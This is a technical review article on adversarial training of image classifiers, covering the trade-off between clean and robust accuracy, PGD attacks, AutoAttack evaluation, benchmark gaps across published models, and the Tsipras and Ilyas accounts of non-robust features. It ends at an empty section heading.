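# Adversarial training and clean accuracy: whether robustness must cost accuracy, and whether training in two phases avoids the cost

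## What clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training are

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small malicious changes to its inputs do not change its answers. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns images to categories. Adversarial training takes extra computing time, and the resulting network usually classifies ordinary images less accurately than the same network trained normally. The comparisons in *VanillaBench* (2026) show that this loss of accuracy persists in recent models.

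Adversarial training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues identified in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less damaging. One of their networks still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when heavy noise had made them almost unreadable, but it misclassified every adversarial example, even though those changes were much fainter.

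A classifier's clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after an attacker has changed each one within a fixed limit. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave any input unchanged.

Most of the measurements come from three collections of labelled images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided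 Detection* (2016).

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change an attacker can make to an input. Its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), and all of them may move at once. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 instead lets the attacker move a single value by 127 levels, for example,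 or all 3,072 by about two levels each. Robust accuracies measured under different norms are therefore not comparable.

Robust accuracies at different budgets are not comparable either. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for a single ResNet-18, a small standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of budgets. Its accuracy is 92.08% on clean images, 86.44% at 1/255, 80.44% at 2/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. The usual budgets are conventions that researchers pick so that a person would still give the altered image its original label.

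### The two training objectives

Training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for the input x. With E for the average over the data and δ for the attacker's change, the two goals that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compare are these:

| Standard training | Adversarial training |
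|---|---|
| minimise over θ: E[ L(x, y; θ) ] | minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ] |

Adversarial training differs from ordinary training only in the "max". The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training step, which keeps the changed inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The two steps alternate on each batch, so the attack always targets the current network.

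Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that this matters less than one would expect. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights, so one search is nearly as good as many. This evidence comes from experiments with attacks that follow gradients, and it does not rule out a rare higher peak.

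Their search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to move each input value to raise the loss. It moves every value a fixed step in that direction, returns any value that has left the allowed region to the region's edge, and repeats.

For example, suppose a classifier with two features computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The input (0.6, 0.4), whose true class is +1, has a score of 0.8, so the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.37. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.2.

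The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.62, +0.31). PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the signs, so it lowers the first feature by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. At the new point, (0.4, 0.6), the score is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60, so the classifier is still right, but just barely. A second step would reach (0.2, 0.8), where each feature is 0.4 from its starting value. That exceeds the budget, so the projection moves the point back to (0.3, 0.7). The score is now −0.1, and the classifier is wrong.

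Suppose the outer step of training updates the two weights once on the attacked point, with a learning rate of 1. They move from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.63). The original input now scores 1.04, and the worst attack within the budget lowers that to 0.20, so the model still classifies it correctly. An update on the clean input would have left a worst-case score of 0.04.

The worst attack on a linear classifier lowers its score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights (here 0.3 × 3 = 0.9). That sum grows with the number of features. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this to explain why invisible changes do so much damage: thousands of tiny changes, all in the harmful direction, add up. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under attack with ε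 = 0.25.

### What it costs in computing time

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ten steps need ten of each before the pass that updates the weights. According to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020), an iteration therefore takes eleven times as much computation as a normal one.

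The measured increase in training time is somewhat smaller than elevenfold. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with both standard training and ten-step PGD, using the same hardware and the same number of passes through the data. ResNet-50 took 1.1 hours with standard training and 6.8 hours with PGD, a factor of 6.2. WideResNet-28x10, a larger network, took 2.2 and 14.7 hours, a factor of 6.7. These factors are probably below eleven because an attack step does not repeat some of the work, such as loading images and computing gradients for the weights. The extra training time was the original reason for training on clean examples first and switching to adversarial ones later.

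Another way to shorten training is to use an attack that needs less computation. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step instead of many small ones. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work well if the step starts from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 12 minutes of training gave 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% robust accuracy. Seven-step PGD, with the same engineering shortcuts, took 69 minutes and gave 82.46% and 50.69%. But the faster method is sensitive to step size. When they increased the step from 10/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy was still high at 86.05%, but robust accuracy against PGD was zero.

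### Epochs, learning rates and robust overfitting

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes during training. For the WideResNet, Gupta and colleagues started with a rate of 0.1, divided it by ten after epochs 100, 105 and 150, and stopped training at epoch 155. The schedule matters more in adversarial training than in standard training, because the first drop in the rate tends to cause a particular failure.

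In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. They found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove it. The best remedy was to stop training early and keep the weights from the peak.

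Eight points is larger than many improvements that robustness papers report. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped early, matched almost all the newer algorithms of the time. A schedule with fewer adversarial epochs may look better only because it has had less time to overfit, so a fair comparison stops each schedule at its best point.

### Why the attack used for testing matters

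Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because a stronger attack might succeed on images where the tested attack failed. For example, with the same weights and the same attack budget, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

The gap is sometimes very large. If a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its predicted labels. Researchers call such effects gradient masking.

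Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch these cases without hand-tuning for each defence. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients, so masking cannot stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to flip the answer.

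Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model had 92.82% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have suggested that it avoided the trade-off entirely, but AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 26.93%. Claims to have achieved both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy deserve suspicion until they have passed a test of this kind, and Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

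### The trade-off curve, and four senses of "must"

Of the two models from Wong and colleagues above, the one-step model was 1.35 points more accurate on clean images, and the PGD model was 4.63 points more accurate under attack. The trade-off curve is the best clean accuracy reachable at each level of robust accuracy, for given data, architecture and compute. A method can move a model along this curve, raising one accuracy and lowering the other, or it can reach points that were previously out of reach. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives the exact curve for the two kinds of error in linear regression, assuming unlimited data and computing power. For deep networks, researchers have only the results of actual training runs, so it is hard to tell whether a method has moved a model along the curve or reached a point that was previously out of reach.

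"Robustness must cost accuracy" can mean four different things.

The claim that robustness must reduce accuracy can mean that no classifier could have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The conflict would then come from the data distribution, so larger networks or more examples would not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a distribution they constructed.

It can mean that the chosen class of models contains no such classifier, though a richer class might. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different answers, whereas a large enough neural network can. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, although standard training of the same networks worked.

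The model class may also contain a robust classifier that the available data are not enough to find. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) discuss a case from Schmidt and colleagues of separating two clouds of points in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn to do this accurately, but learning to do it robustly takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of d.

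Finally, the training procedure may fail to find the classifier even when the data suffice. A better procedure would then help, if an efficient one exists. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where relatively few examples determine a robust classifier, but methods that work from statistical averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need exponentially many queries to find it. Two-phase schedules reorder clean and adversarial examples without changing the data distribution, the architecture or the number of examples, so they can recover only the accuracy that the usual training procedure loses.

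## How much clean accuracy adversarially trained models lose

Researchers at first expected adversarial training to raise clean accuracy. Image classifiers already benefited from data augmentation, which adds flipped, shifted or recoloured copies of the training images under the same labels. A good classifier should ignore such changes, as well as changes too small for a person to notice. Tsipras and colleagues describe a popular view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" augmentation because it picks the altered copy with the highest loss, from which the model has the most to learn. Early results on small datasets supported this view, as test accuracy rose slightly.

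Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found a small loss of clean accuracy. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, on batches that were half clean and half adversarial, using a one-step attack with budgets of up to 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, while accuracy under the one-step attack at 16/255 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. In a deeper version of the network, clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.1%.

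The adversarially trained network lost less than one point of clean accuracy, but it resisted only a weak attack. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attack in many small steps at 16/255, the network scored 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the standard one. Training on multi-step attacks gave no robustness and significantly lowered clean accuracy.

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, measured a larger loss on ImageNet at a much smaller budget, about 1.3/255. They trained each network for 90 epochs, once normally and once against a one-step attack. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.84% to 71.52%, and that of AlexNet, an older network, from 58.28% to 50.59%. This time the robustness was real, at least at that budget. PGD failed against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 81% of cases, compared with under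 1% for the standard one.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training helped clean accuracy on small datasets but hurt it on ImageNet because it acts as a regulariser, meaning a restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A network trained on few examples tends to memorise them, so a restriction lowers its test error. ImageNet networks of the time still made many mistakes on their training images, so a further restriction could add more errors than it prevented.

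Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on only clean examples for up to the first 40,000 of about 150,000 iterations. Delaying adversarial training this way changed final clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but longer delays reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points.

### More training data and larger budgets

If the regulariser explanation is right, adversarial training should help when the training set is small and stop helping as it grows. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes, with standard training and with adversarial training at several budgets.

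With few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and much less on the other two datasets. As the training set grew, the advantage shrank and eventually became a loss. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ignoring small pixel changes may be less useful for recognising natural images than for recognising digits.

The result fits the idea that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, but that idea does not explain why a loss remains with the full dataset. Tsipras and colleagues attributed the loss to a conflict in the data between accuracy and robustness, and proved that this conflict exists for a distribution they constructed. The fact that the loss grows with more examples is only weak evidence for such a conflict, since Raghunathan and colleagues later found a gap in clean accuracy that shrinks as labelled data increase.

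The same work also isolates the loss in clean accuracy unusually well, because the network and dataset stay fixed while the training objective changes. The network is a small ResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10, and each robust accuracy is measured at the perturbation budget used in training.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial examples only | Robust accuracy, adversarial examples only | Clean accuracy, half clean examples | Robust accuracy, half clean examples |
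|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The loss in clean accuracy roughly doubles each time the perturbation budget doubles, from 2.6 points to 5.7 and then 12.6. Mixing in clean examples at 8/255 raises clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Kurakin and colleagues also used half-clean batches, which may be another reason their loss was so small.

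On MNIST, adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (about 25/255) does not lower clean accuracy, even with the full training set. The standard network has 99.31% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one has 99.36%. Clean accuracy falls only at larger budgets, and the loss reaches 1.9 points at 0.3. A budget of 0.1 would be very large for CIFAR-10, so the loss depends on the task as well as on the size of the perturbation.

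### The gap across 186 published models

Robustness papers usually report a new model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four main lists.

It uses several reference models. Four come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results: the best standard model, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one available when the robust model appeared. Another is a standard model with the same or a similar architecture, which comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The table gives mean gaps in percentage points, with the number of exact architecture matches in brackets.

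| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
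| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

The measured loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on which standard model the robust model is compared with. On ImageNet, more than half of the gap to the best standard model disappears when both models have the same architecture. The best standard models are often larger or newer designs, and some were trained on far more images, so much of their lead over a robust ResNet is not due to adversarial training.

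An average over every published model is also a poor measure of how much clean accuracy models lose by becoming robust. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list on RobustBench includes four failed defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies below 2%. They make the average loss look smaller, although they are barely robust. The list also includes a five-layer network with provable robustness and only 44.73% clean accuracy, which makes the average loss look larger.

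The ten most robust models in each setting give a better idea of what strong robustness costs. *VanillaBench* compares them with standard models that used no extra data:

| Setting | Mean gap to best standard model | Mean gap to median standard model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −5.85 | −5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −5.70 | −4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −21.21 | −15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −13.06 | −4.56 |

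In all four settings, the most robust models fall short of the best standard model's clean accuracy by less than the average robust model does. So across published models, more robustness does not go with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The most robust models have larger networks and more training data, which raise both clean and robust accuracy and hide the trade-off that appears when network size and training data stay fixed.

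*VanillaBench* reports two small exceptions in which a robust model has higher clean accuracy than the standard model matched to it by architecture, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 exception depends on an inexact match, and every robust model with an exact match in that setting loses at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet exception remains among exact matches, but a difference in training recipes could easily produce a margin that small.

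### How far to trust these gaps

For 94 of the 184 architecture matches, the benchmark uses a related network as a proxy because nobody has published a standard accuracy for the exact one. For WideResNet-70-16, which many of the strongest CIFAR models use, the proxy is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, with an accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Another smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0%, so the proxy probably understates what WideResNet-70-16 would achieve with standard training, and therefore how much accuracy adversarial training loses.

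On CIFAR-100, the proxies cause a more serious error in the opposite direction. *VanillaBench* reports that a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its match. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with a standard WideResNet-28-10, which has 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the loss would be about 5.6 points. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has six WideResNet-70-16 models, and correcting only those would shrink the mean gap by about 2.3 points. The exact-match figure of −13.96 is therefore safer than −17.47, although it covers only ten models.

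Reference models with exactly matching architectures still differ in training. RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78% on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points below the *VanillaBench* figure for the same architecture. Many ImageNet reference models were trained with older recipes even though better ones exist, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller.

Training data is probably the largest difference between the robust and standard models. Many recent robust models were trained on millions of synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data, while the matched standard models generally were not. If both used the same data and recipe, the loss could well be larger than 8 points, as it was for the small ResNet above.

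The benchmark's models date from 2018 to 2024, so its averages describe models published in those years more than the current state of the art. Some of its figure captions mix up clean and robust accuracy, so its tables are more reliable. One caption says no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

### The most robust models now

The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is still a 2024 model, a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network, near the bottom of the same list, has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. In six years, the best robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points and clean accuracy rose by 6.5.

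*VanillaBench* lists a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. This model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. RobustBench ranks it second because attacks adapted to that operation reduce its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

RobustBench also lists MixedNUTS, which combines a standard and a robust network and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The top entry for CIFAR-100 has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

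The leaderboard does not include every strong result. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, on real and synthetic images. Their largest model, trained for 10,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images, reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A version trained for CIFAR-100 reached 82.45% and 44.07%. Both models beat the RobustBench leaders on both measures. With the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 97.00% and robust accuracy was 86.06%.

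The synthetic images account for much of this. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and synthetic data. It had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD when trained on only the real CIFAR-10 training set. Training on only synthetic images, with the same architecture and attack budget, raised both by about 17 points, to 94.41% and 73.56%.

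The same effect appears in results over time. According to *VanillaBench*, the mean clean accuracy of new robust CIFAR-10 models was 87.14% in 2018, 87.50% in 2022 and 93.16% in 2023. All four 2023 models on RobustBench used at least 10 million synthetic images.

Wu and colleagues' results do not show how much clean accuracy their transformer lost to adversarial training, because they do not include the same transformer trained normally on the same 50 million images. Its 95.76% on CIFAR-10 is almost equal to the 96.0% that *VanillaBench* gives for a standard WideResNet-28-10, but a normally trained version of the transformer could score well above both. The best standard CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 99.50%.

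On ImageNet the leading robust models are also large and recent designs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, selected four strong ones, all trained against PGD at 4/255, and confirmed their accuracies on a random sample of 1,000 images:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
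| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 images, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the order of the last two models is uncertain. Swin-L is clearly ahead of ResNet-101 on both measures. It also has over four times as many parameters and a longer training schedule. At a budget of 4/255, an attacker can still make Swin-L misclassify more than a third of the images.

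## Tsipras et al.: data on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the features a classifier relies on. Some features predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them. Using an artificial distribution, they prove that giving up these features can lower accuracy even with unlimited data. The distribution is still a standard illustration of the trade-off, and Zhao (2026) uses it this way in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

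### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example has d + 1 features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features independently follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that ignores the strong feature and predicts the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

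An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, a small change compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. This budget is far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

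### Why no classifier escapes the conflict

By Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more.

The proof splits the examples by whether the strong feature agrees with the label. Let A be the classifier's clean error rate on examples where the two agree, and B the rate where they disagree. The overall clean error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ.

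The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves the strong one alone, which gives the weak features the distribution of the opposite label. An attacked example of class +1 with x₁ = +1 therefore has the same distribution as a clean example of class −1 with x₁ = +1, where the strong feature disagrees with the label. A classifier cannot tell the two apart, so it is right on the attacked example exactly as often as it is wrong on the clean one. Over both classes, its accuracy under attack is B when the strong feature agrees with the label and A when it disagrees, or pB + (1 − p)A overall.

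The last step is to compare this with the clean error. The term pB equals p/(1 − p) times (1 − p)B, and (1 − p)A is at most p/(1 − p) times pA because p is at least one half. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. At 96% the limit is 76%, and at 99% it is 19%.

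The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, combines the strong feature with the weak ones. In the example above, it is right 99.95% of the time on clean data and at most 0.6% of the time under attack. The bound holds even for a classifier computed from the exact distribution, so neither more data nor a different training schedule would help.

### Why standard training does not find the robust classifier

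A classifier that uses only the strong feature is reasonably accurate and robust on this distribution, but Tsipras and colleagues show in Theorem 2.2 that standard training does not find it. The theorem covers a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises every example that is not on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. It assumes unlimited data, a weight vector of length 1, p of at most 0.975 and η of at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 when d is 10,000.

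Under these conditions, standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2η. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p, and the robust accuracy stays at p for any budget below 1.

Standard training shifts weight to the weak features because the strong feature is wrong on at least 2.5% of examples. A classifier with most of its weight on the strong feature has a large loss on those examples, and it can lower that loss by relying more on the weak features, whose average is almost always right. In adversarial training, a unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the correct class's score on average, but the attacker can subtract ε, which is at least twice as much. The best weight for every weak feature is therefore zero.

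### What the argument assumes about real images

The conflict arises only if the strong feature is imperfect, because if p were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and have perfect clean and robust accuracy. More generally, robustness on this distribution never has to lower clean accuracy by more than 1 − p, which is five points in the example. For the argument to explain a twelve-point loss on CIFAR-10, a classifier that used only the images' robust features would have to misclassify about 12% of them.

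The attacker must also be able to reverse the weak features. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier still has 97.7% accuracy under attack, which is higher than the strong feature's accuracy. With a budget of 0.03, it has 50%. The independence of the noise also matters, because averaging removes noise only if it differs from feature to feature, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together.

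Most importantly, real images must contain weak features like these, which are useful in large numbers but which attacks within the usual budgets can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues looked for them in MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. A pixel should help a linear classifier under attack only if its correlation with the label is at least about as large as the budget. Consistent with this, the standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold.

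Tsipras et al. then used standard training to fit a classifier on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With only a few pixels, the classifier was more robust than one trained adversarially on all the pixels.

On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test results contain a mistake. They list 70.05% clean accuracy and 74.65% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained classifier, but robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

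This is weak evidence for a conflict in the data, because a linear classifier is so restricted. Tsipras and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on all ten digits at the same budget, and it lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy and had 92.86% robust accuracy. So most of the linear classifier's loss probably comes from its simplicity. They also point out that some weak correlations in a limited sample arise by chance, and a standard classifier will use those too.

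### Non-robust features in photographs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provided much better evidence that natural images contain such features. Several of these researchers had also worked on the MNIST experiments.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the artificial example, the average for the strong feature falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack, so it is robustly useful. The average for each weak feature falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so all are non-robust.

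To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They used PGD to change each CIFAR-10 image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then gave the image that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in another they always chose the class after the correct one in the list. They trained new networks on these images in the standard way and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images. They did the same with a reduced ImageNet of nine broad classes.

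| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks must have learned from the small changes, so those changes contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the class.

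The version with random classes is slightly less convincing because the changes can also affect robust features a little. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that found this effect produces a small amount of accuracy. The version with the next class avoids the problem because the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong class, so learning from it would lower accuracy on the test images. When Ilyas and colleagues built the same two CIFAR-10 datasets with an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one, accuracy fell to 25.2% and 5.8%.

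In another experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They took a randomly chosen training image and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same values as a different, target image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the changed image the target's label. This image should contain the features that the network uses for the target, and its other features should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. All accuracies below are for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

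| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A new network trained in the standard way on the images rebuilt with the robust network, without any adversarial examples, was considerably robust. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered its robust accuracy by no more than two points. So whether standard training produces a robust network depends partly on which features the data contain.

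These experiments are strong evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features and that standard networks rely on them. They do not establish that robust features alone are insufficient for full accuracy, which the argument also requires. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a distribution that has non-robust features but still allows a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Adversarial training finds that classifier, while standard training finds one that is accurate but fragile. Non-robust features can therefore explain why standard networks are vulnerable without implying that robustness must reduce accuracy.

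They are also not the only source of vulnerability. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns, so networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images.

### Does the attack change the correct label?

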